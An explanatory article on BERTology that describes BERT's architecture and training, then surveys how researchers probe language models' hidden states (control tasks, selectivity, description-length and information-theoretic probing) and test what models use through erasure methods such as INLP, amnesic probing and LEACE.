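# BERTology: what academic research learned about the insides of pretrained language models

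## What BERT is and why researchers looked inside it

BERT is a language model that Google released in October 2018. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, and most of its training consisted of filling in blanks in English books and Wikipedia articles. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that the model achieved record scores on eleven language-processing tasks. BERTology is the informal name for the research that followed, most of it from 2018 to 2021, into what BERT and similar models learn about language and where in the network they store it. The models behind today's chatbots are far larger but have the same kinds of parts, so much of this work is still relevant to them.

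### One sentence on its way through the network

Google released BERT in two main sizes. Most of the research is on the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training). The BERT paper uses "my dog is hairy" as an example sentence.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. The tokenizer also puts a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token, SEP, at the end, so "My dog is hairy" becomes six tokens. If the input has a second sentence, it follows the separator.

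Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second sentence. The six vectors pass through a stack of 12 layers, each of which takes in six vectors and outputs six. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention is where tokens exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation. In BERT-base every layer has 12 attention heads working side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then computes

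$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. *K*ᵀ is *K* with its rows and columns swapped, so the product *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key and gives, for six tokens, a six-by-six grid of scores. *d*ₖ is the length of a key, here 64. Dividing the scores by its square root keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls. The softmax function turns each row into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. Multiplying by *V* gives every token a weighted average of all the tokens' values. If the row for "hairy" had a weight of 0.7 on "dog", the value vector of "dog" would make up 70 per cent of this head's output for "hairy".

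Joining the 12 results for each token end to end gives 768 numbers again, which another learned matrix blends. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, BERT-base produces 144 grids of attention weights for every input. These grids appeal to researchers largely because anyone can print and look at them.

The feed-forward layer works on each token alone:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=f(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned offsets, and *f* is a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero or close to it. The first matrix expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second shrinks it back. The 3,072 units in the middle are the neurons. The feed-forward layers are the largest part of BERT-base, with about 57 million parameters, compared with 28 million for the attention heads and 23 million for the vocabulary.

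Both parts have residual connections, so the network adds each part's output to its input instead of replacing the input. It then rescales the sum. Each token therefore has one vector that 24 parts add to in turn as it passes through the network, and information that entered early can survive to the end.

After the twelfth layer, an output step turns a token's hidden state into a probability for each of the 30,000 word pieces.

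### Training on blanks, then on a task

That last step is needed for masked-word prediction, the main training task. The training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict the original token at each of those positions. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask token 80 per cent of the time, replaces it with a random word 10 per cent of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged 10 per cent of the time. The network has to predict "hairy" in all three cases.

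The mixture is there because the mask token never appears when people later use the model. As a side effect, the network has to maintain a context-dependent vector at every position, not only the masked ones, because any word in the input might be a random replacement or a prediction target. Researchers could later take the hidden state of any ordinary word and expect it to contain information about that word in context.

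The second task was next-sentence prediction. BERT received two passages and had to classify the second as the true continuation of the first or as a random passage from elsewhere. For example, "The man went to the store" might be followed by "he bought a gallon of milk" or by an unrelated sentence about penguins. Devlin and colleagues found that leaving this task out lowered scores by 3.5 points on a test of matching questions to answers, and by about half a point on two others. But *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), the first survey of research on BERT, cites several later studies in which dropping the task did no harm or helped slightly.

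This stage, called pretraining, uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task with labelled examples. In natural language inference, for instance, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The user feeds in both sentences, takes the final hidden state *C* of the CLS token, and adds a matrix *W* with a row of 768 weights for each of the three answers, only 2,304 new weights in all. The answer probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ). Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, usually in two to four passes over the examples. For tasks that label single words, the classifier uses each word's own hidden state instead.

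Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any result in the paper. Because so little was added after pretraining, high scores seemed to come mostly from what the network had already learned. Much of BERTology was an attempt to find out what that was.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, which means each token can draw on every other token, to its left and right. GPT models are decoders, which predict the next word from the words before it. The two architectures are nearly the same, but a decoder sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In "my dog is hairy", a decoder's vector for "dog" can contain information about "my" but not about "hairy".

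Google gave BERT-base the same dimensions as OpenAI's first GPT, so the two models were fairly comparable. BERT-base averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tests, and GPT averaged 75.1, but BERT also had more training data. To isolate the effect of context from both sides, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD, which involves finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, while the two-sided version scored 87.9. On judging whether a film review is positive, the left-to-right version scored only half a point lower. Context from both sides evidently helps much more on some tasks than on others.

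In an encoder such as BERT, the whole sentence is available from the first layer, so the model's analysis of it develops only from layer to layer, whereas in a decoder it also has to develop from word to word. For this reason, *Derivational Probing* (2025), a study of how sentence structure emerges across layers, still uses BERT-base and BERT-large.

Decoders have since taken over most of the field because they generate text, but encoders are still widely used where the output is a label or a search result. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) count 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025. They also trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while the decoders did better at generation. A 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter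 decoder at natural language inference, even after the decoder had received extra training on masked words.

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues trained ModernBERT, the best-known update of BERT, on 2 trillion tokens (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). They masked 30 per cent of the tokens and dropped next-sentence prediction. ModernBERT accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, and its base version has 22 layers. Researchers have continued to develop encoders since, partly by converting decoders into encoders, as *NeoMME* (2026) describes. According to *UltraBERT* (2026), the modernised encoders still tend to excel at either classification or retrieval, but not both.

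### The pipeline that BERT did without

Before neural networks became the standard approach, a language-processing system typically passed text through a series of separate programs, most of which relied on examples that linguists had labelled by hand. This series is called the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline. In the sentence "Maria sold her car to a neighbour", part-of-speech tagging marks "sold" as a verb and "car" as a noun. Parsing works out the grammatical structure of the sentence. Entity recognition identifies "Maria" as a person, and semantic role labelling finds the seller, the thing sold and the buyer. Coreference resolution connects "her" with "Maria".

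The usual form of a parse in this literature is the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on:

```
sold
├── Maria          (subject)
├── car            (object)
│   └── her        (possessive)
└── neighbour      (recipient)
    ├── to         (preposition)
    └── a          (article)
```

Every word in the tree except the top one is attached to exactly one word above it, so seven words have six links. Distance in the tree can differ from distance in the sentence. For example, "sold" and "neighbour" are linked even though they are five places apart, while "to" and "a" are next to each other but not linked.

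BERT's pretraining data included no linguistic tags or syntax trees. Yet the fine-tuned model beat systems that had such help, which suggested that it might have learned some of the same distinctions by itself. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the research on neural language systems as a search inside the networks for the linguistic concepts that engineers used to supply by hand. Those concepts gave BERTology a ready list of things to look for, but using them assumed that a network would divide up grammar the way linguists do. A network could handle grammar well and still divide it up differently.

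### How a field formed around one model

BERT scored about as well as humans on some language tests, but nothing in its design explained why. On SQuAD, its best version scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, it got 86.3 per cent right, compared with 85 for a human expert and 88 for five annotators together. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, had presented the architecture to academics as a series of arbitrary decisions that happened to work and were not based on insights about language. Vaswani and colleagues had noticed that many heads in their translation model seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences, but they mentioned this only as a side observation.

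BERT was also practical to study. Google published the code and the trained weights, so a university group could download BERT-base, run it on ordinary hardware and read every number inside it. Training new variants from scratch was much more expensive, and Rogers and colleagues give this as one reason so many people studied the finished model instead. Fashion played a part as well. "Everybody was writing papers about BERT," Anna Rogers told Quanta Magazine. Researchers could not download and inspect GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and for a while researchers in the field disapproved of papers about a private product.

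Researchers were asking these questions before BERT. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace focused studies of linguistic structure in neural language models back to 2016, when researchers studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. ELMo, an influential model from early 2018, combined two such networks, one reading left to right and the other right to left, to give each word a vector that depended on its context.

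The first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing neural networks for language, took place in October 2018, the month of BERT's release. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, by the organisers Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. The prize-winning paper studied a recurrent network. It decoded from the network's internal states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and found that adjusting those states towards the correct answer improved the network's word predictions. Only two submissions examined the transformer's encoder. One of them found syntactic information at every layer and semantic information that was easier to decode in higher layers, a pattern that BERT researchers soon debated.

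The subject grew quickly. In 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics added a track for it, one of four new ones according to the proceedings of ACL 2020. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* lists 95 submissions to the track and 29 acceptances. By then the survey by Rogers and colleagues covered more than 150 studies of BERT. A separate community, called mechanistic interpretability, was forming that same year.

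Those studies rely on a few methods. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen hidden states to see whether it can recover a property such as part of speech. Attention analysis compares attention weights with known relations between words, such as that between a verb and its object. Fill-in-the-blank tests use BERT's own training task and check which word it ranks highest in a sentence such as "Cats like to chase ___". Interventions remove or alter something inside the network and measure how the output changes. Challenge sets are test sentences on which a fine-tuned model will fail if it relies on a suspected shortcut.

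These methods can give conflicting results, even about which of two models captures syntax better. In one comparison, RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture but trained longer on more data, scored below BERT with one technique for extracting syntax trees and above it with another. Rogers and colleagues cite this comparison as a warning against trusting any single test.

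## How probes work and when a high score means something

Many claims about what BERT has learned rest on probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a network's hidden states. If a probe can do this, the network must contain that information in some form. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the method to two 2015 studies of fixed word vectors. But by the time BERT came out, researchers already had reason to suspect that a high score could come from the probe as much as from the network.

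### A probing experiment step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of BERT-base distinguishes parts of speech. The researcher first freezes the model's weights so that they cannot change. The part-of-speech labels often come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 parts of speech. Its standard training portion has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words.

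The researcher runs these sentences through the frozen model and saves each word's hidden state at layer six, averaging the vectors when the tokenizer has split a word. This produces a table with a vector and a tag in each row. A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *A* is a matrix with a row of 768 weights for each tag, and *b* is a list of 45 offsets. Training adjusts only these 34,605 numbers. The probe receives one vector at a time, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from that vector. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences. Variants classify pairs of phrases (edge probing) or predict distances in a parse tree (the structural probe).

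In Belinkov's notation, a model *f* turns a text *x* into a hidden state *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and a probe *g* predicts a property *z* from *f*ₗ(*x*). The probe's score depends on *g* and the labelled data as well as on *f*, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about *f* alone.

A score also means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. That would be a poor score for tagging English parts of speech, because giving every word its most frequent tag is 89.9 per cent accurate on the Penn Treebank. Other common baselines are probes on word vectors that ignore context and probes on untrained networks. Some studies add an upper bound, such as human accuracy or the score of a model built for the task.

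### Untrained networks that score well

The untrained baseline was surprisingly strong. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained on word prediction, translation and two other tasks, as well as untrained LSTMs with random weights. On parts of speech, the best trained network reached 97.0 per cent and an untrained one 93.8. The gap was wider on supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels that come close to a full parse, where the scores were 93.1 and 85.4.

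A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but it still mixes the neighbouring words into each hidden state in the same way every time. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe identified the nearby words and memorised which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to predict the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. They also cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent. Part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained network's first layer then fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent that the most-frequent-tag rule achieved with the same data. Accuracy on the best trained network was still 94.8 per cent. Its hidden states evidently grouped words in a way that a probe could learn from few examples.

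### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word type, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary, a random tag, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The sentence from the previous section might come out like this:

| Word | sold | her | car | to | a | neighbour |
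|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | verb | pronoun | noun | preposition | determiner | noun |
| Control label | noun | preposition | verb | noun | adjective | determiner |

"Car" and "neighbour" are both nouns, but their control labels have nothing to do with each other. No grammatical knowledge in the hidden state helps here. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its label, and it can only guess at words that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels from the real distribution of tags, so that common tags stayed common. They define selectivity as

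$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They ran the experiment on ELMo, not BERT. The table gives their results in per cent for its first context-dependent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

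Out of 1,000 test words, the large probe tags 973 correctly and the linear probe 972. On the control labels, the large probe gets 928 right and the linear probe 712. The large probe could therefore have reached nearly its whole score by memorising each word's label, and it might have scored almost as well on hidden states with no grammatical organisation. The linear probe gets 260 fewer words right when the labels don't follow grammar, so its tagging score depends much more on how ELMo arranges its vectors and is better evidence about ELMo.

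In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe also often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, where the annotators had labelled it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe found separate signs of plurality and of a proper noun in the hidden state and combined them itself.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help, but very small hidden layers did. In the test on dependency links, the control rule attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last. The simplest probe found 89.0 per cent of the real links, with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3 per cent, but its selectivity was −0.7, which means that it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar. Its extra accuracy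 might still reflect real information about syntax trees that the simplest probe cannot extract.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and its second layer 96.6, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, which helps a probe guess tags without any representation of part of speech.

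Control tasks have their own weaknesses. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5 per cent on control labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the least trustworthy method in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study traces the conflict to the assumption that random labels can only be learned by the probe. But the hidden state already contains the word's identity, which determines the label.

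### Counting the effort

Zhang and Bowman could separate trained from untrained networks when they trained the probe on less data, and Hewitt and Liang made their larger probes more selective by reducing their size. Instead of adjusting data or probe size, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a single measure that increases when a probe needs more data or a more complex model to predict the labels accurately.

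They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. How many bits must Alice send for Bob to know every label? In the online version of the code, the two agree beforehand on a type of probe and on exactly how to train it. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the data. The total length is

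$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here *K* is the number of possible labels, *S* is the number of blocks, and *t*₁ is the number of examples in the first block. For each example *j* in a later block *Bᵢ*, *xⱼ* is the hidden state, *yⱼ* is the correct label, and *pᵢ*(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*) is the probability that the probe assigns to that label after training on all the earlier blocks. With 45 tags, each label in the first block takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits to encode. A later label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.04 bits at 0.97. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well therefore produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

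Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

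On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the code for the random labels was almost twice as long. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, but their code was never shorter. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, accuracy was 97.8 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent on the same layer with random weights, but the code was about 50 per cent longer with random weights (294 kilobits compared with 192).

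A second way of computing the code length, which includes the probe's own weights, gave similar results. This method also removed unneeded units during training, leaving 33 to 75 in each of the probe's hidden layers for real tags and 137 to 481 for control labels.

The two remedies do not always agree. For parts of speech, selectivity ranks ELMo's second layer above its first, and code length reverses the order. The results conflict less than they seem to, because selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to identify and code length does not. Still, which layer represents parts of speech best depends on how "best" is defined.

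### The sentence already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the whole enterprise. If probing means finding out how much information a hidden state has about a label, they argue, the natural quantity is mutual information:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

*T* is the label and *R* the hidden state. *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no computation on *R* can increase its information about *T*. BERT is itself a computation on the sentence *S*. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, it is also possible in principle to compute the sentence back from them, which gives

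$$I(T;S)\ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))\ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S)))=I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are equal, so the term for BERT must equal them too. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence alone. The proof uses nothing specific to BERT, so it would also apply to an untrained network, provided its vectors were all different.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. They also reject the preference for simple probes, because a probe's errors can only inflate the estimate of the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes memorising its words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, in which "love"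 is always a noun or always a verb, although in English it can be either.

They then measured what context adds in practice by training large probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and comparing them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, a part-of-speech tag has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits of it unexplained, and the BERT probe left 0.23. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, so tagging is evidently a weak test of whether a model uses context. BERT was ahead in every language at predicting the type of a dependency link, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

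In theory BERT cannot do worse than fixed word vectors in this comparison, because a word's fixed vector can be computed from its hidden state. In practice it did worse in Turkish and several other languages, because real probes learn from limited data. This is also the best reply to the theorem, since what matters about a representation is how easily a later layer or a small classifier can extract the information. A file and its encrypted copy contain the same information in the theorem's sense, but the encrypted copy is useless to someone without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020), a later paper that Pimentel also worked on, proposes reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, because either number alone is easy to game.

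### Information that the task does not need

A network may not use information that can easily be extracted from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference with a restricted set of examples. In one version, both sentences in each of the 69,652 training pairs had a main verb in the past tense. Tense could not help to tell the answers apart, so the networks did not need to represent it.

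Probes still found this information. In one LSTM trained on the restricted data, they identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between restricted and ordinary data.

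They repeated the test with artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of it, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. None of these networks was a transformer, so the size of the effect in BERT may differ. But a probe can still detect information that a model doesn't use, so researchers run erasure experiments, which remove a property from the hidden states and check whether the model's output changes.

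Belinkov advises matching the control to the question. He recommends control tasks for properties of words and restricted datasets like Ravichander's for properties of sentences. A study of how easily a probe can extract a property should also measure the probe's complexity, and a study of which properties the model uses has to intervene in the model. With such controls, he thinks probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but he doubts absolute claims that a representation is good. He also notes that, whatever the control, a probe can only look for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled.

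### Predicting the hidden state from the features

Two probe scores are hard to compare if the tasks differ in difficulty. Scores are also hard to interpret when properties are correlated. For example, a probe for part of speech may rely on word identity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both problems by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a word's hidden state from known features of the word. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the regression misses.

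For BERT-base, one group of features described syntax, including part of speech, type of dependency link and depth in the tree. Another described the word itself with its fastText vector. Removing the word vectors raised the error more, but removing the syntactic features also raised it, even with the word vectors still there. This is good evidence that BERT's hidden states reflect syntax beyond what word identity explains, which an ordinary part-of-speech probe leaves in doubt.

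Shen and colleagues found the clearest contrast between probing and reconstruction in wav2vec2, a speech model, after it was fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, but removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction of those layers, so phonetic information was present but made up almost none of the representation. They acknowledge that the method still shows only correlation and that its rankings depend on how richly the researcher describes each group of features. BERT's apparent emphasis on words over syntax may be partly due to the very detailed description that a fastText vector provides.

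### Controls in studies of newer models

Probes remain a standard tool, but doubts about them persist. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many of the older criticisms also apply to the linear probes now common in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to judge a probe's accuracy.

Some studies of newer models use control tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed models including Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. On Chinese text, a linear probe's selectivity for grammatical form rose from 5 points at the bottom of that model to 41 at the top. Its selectivity for the identity of the dictionary word was close to zero throughout, probably because that task also involves recognising words and so is too similar to the control. Halfway up the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B,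 linear probes were again more selective than probes with hidden layers, with 43 points compared with 28.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to a question outside grammar. It took hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both more than sixty times as large as BERT-base, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a successful state above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average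 of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

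## Testing whether a model uses the information it contains

A probe can detect information that a model ignores, as experiments by Ravichander and colleagues suggested. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for a word's meaning and one for its tense. If the next layer multiplied the second number by zero, tense would have no effect on the output, but a probe would detect it perfectly.

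Researchers can test what a network uses by removing information about a property from its hidden states, or by replacing some of its activations with those from another sentence, and then seeing how the output changes.

### Erasing a property one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used way of deleting a property, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They developed it to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, but it works for grammar too. To erase the difference between nouns and verbs, a researcher first trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its score for a hidden state *h* is *w*ᵀ*h*, where *w* is a list of learned weights, so the score depends only on the part of *h* that lies in the direction of *w*. A projection then removes that part:

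$$h'=Ph,\qquad P=I-\frac{ww^{T}}{w^{T}w}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After the projection, every hidden state has a score of zero. The vectors with a score of zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

In two dimensions, let *w* be (0.6, 0.8), and let the hidden states of "car" and "sold" be (2, 1) and (1, −2). Their scores are 2 and −1, so the classifier separates them. The projection moves "car" to (0.8, −0.6) and "sold" to (1.6, −1.2). Both points now lie on the line at right angles to *w*, so both score zero.

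But "sold" is twice as far along that line as "car". If most verbs lie further out than most nouns, a second classifier can still tell them apart. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the second round would reduce every vector to zero. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so more rounds are possible, but each round removes one dimension for a two-way distinction and up to one per label for a property with many labels.

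### Removing parts of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a property from the hidden states of BERT-base's last layer. They then passed the result to the output step and counted how often BERT still predicted the correct word. In their first experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before the removal was about 94 per cent. Since almost any damage to a hidden state lowers accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

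| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
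| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than always guessing the most common label, which is correct for about 59 per cent of words, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the last.

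Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.871). This is a weak test, because six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a property can have a high probe score without the model using it.

A second experiment masked the word, as in BERT's training. Removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, compared with 54.6 in the random control. Most of the loss was on function words. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 on determiners, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 on nouns. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Knowing a missing word's part of speech narrows the candidates much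 more for a determiner than for a noun, because there are only a few determiners but thousands of nouns.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed only the intended property, by adding the correct labels back to the hidden states and retraining the output step. In the first experiment, this fully restored word prediction for coarse parts of speech. For dependency links, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, evidently because removing 738 of 768 directions had destroyed much other information.

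### Too little and too much

INLP can also leave information behind, since it removes only what a linear classifier can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender bias from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0. BERT's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that INLP misses. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

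The opposite problem, collateral damage, turned out to be serious enough to change some of the results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the first BERT experiment. Their run of INLP needed 765 directions to remove the 45 fine-grained tags, compared with 585 in the original, and removing 765 random directions did even more damage. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent before any removal:

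| Method | Dependency links | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Same number of random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Two of the three properties fail the random control with INLP, but all three pass with the newer method, LEACE, so BERT's predictions do depend on them. However, the drop from removing coarse part-of-speech information is about 4 points with LEACE, far less than the original 32.

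*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training of classifiers with a single formula. It rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can learn nothing useful about a label exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. A linear classifier's average output for nouns depends only on the average noun vector. If that is also the average verb vector, the classifier cannot improve on a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss function (the family that includes the usual training objectives). It is therefore enough to bring the averages together:

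$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is a hidden state and *μ* is the average hidden state. *W* rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and independently, *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives every class the same average, and the proof shows that no other linear edit with this guarantee changes the hidden states less in mean squared distance. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's hidden states, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. Mean projection, a simpler technique, also works with class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less.

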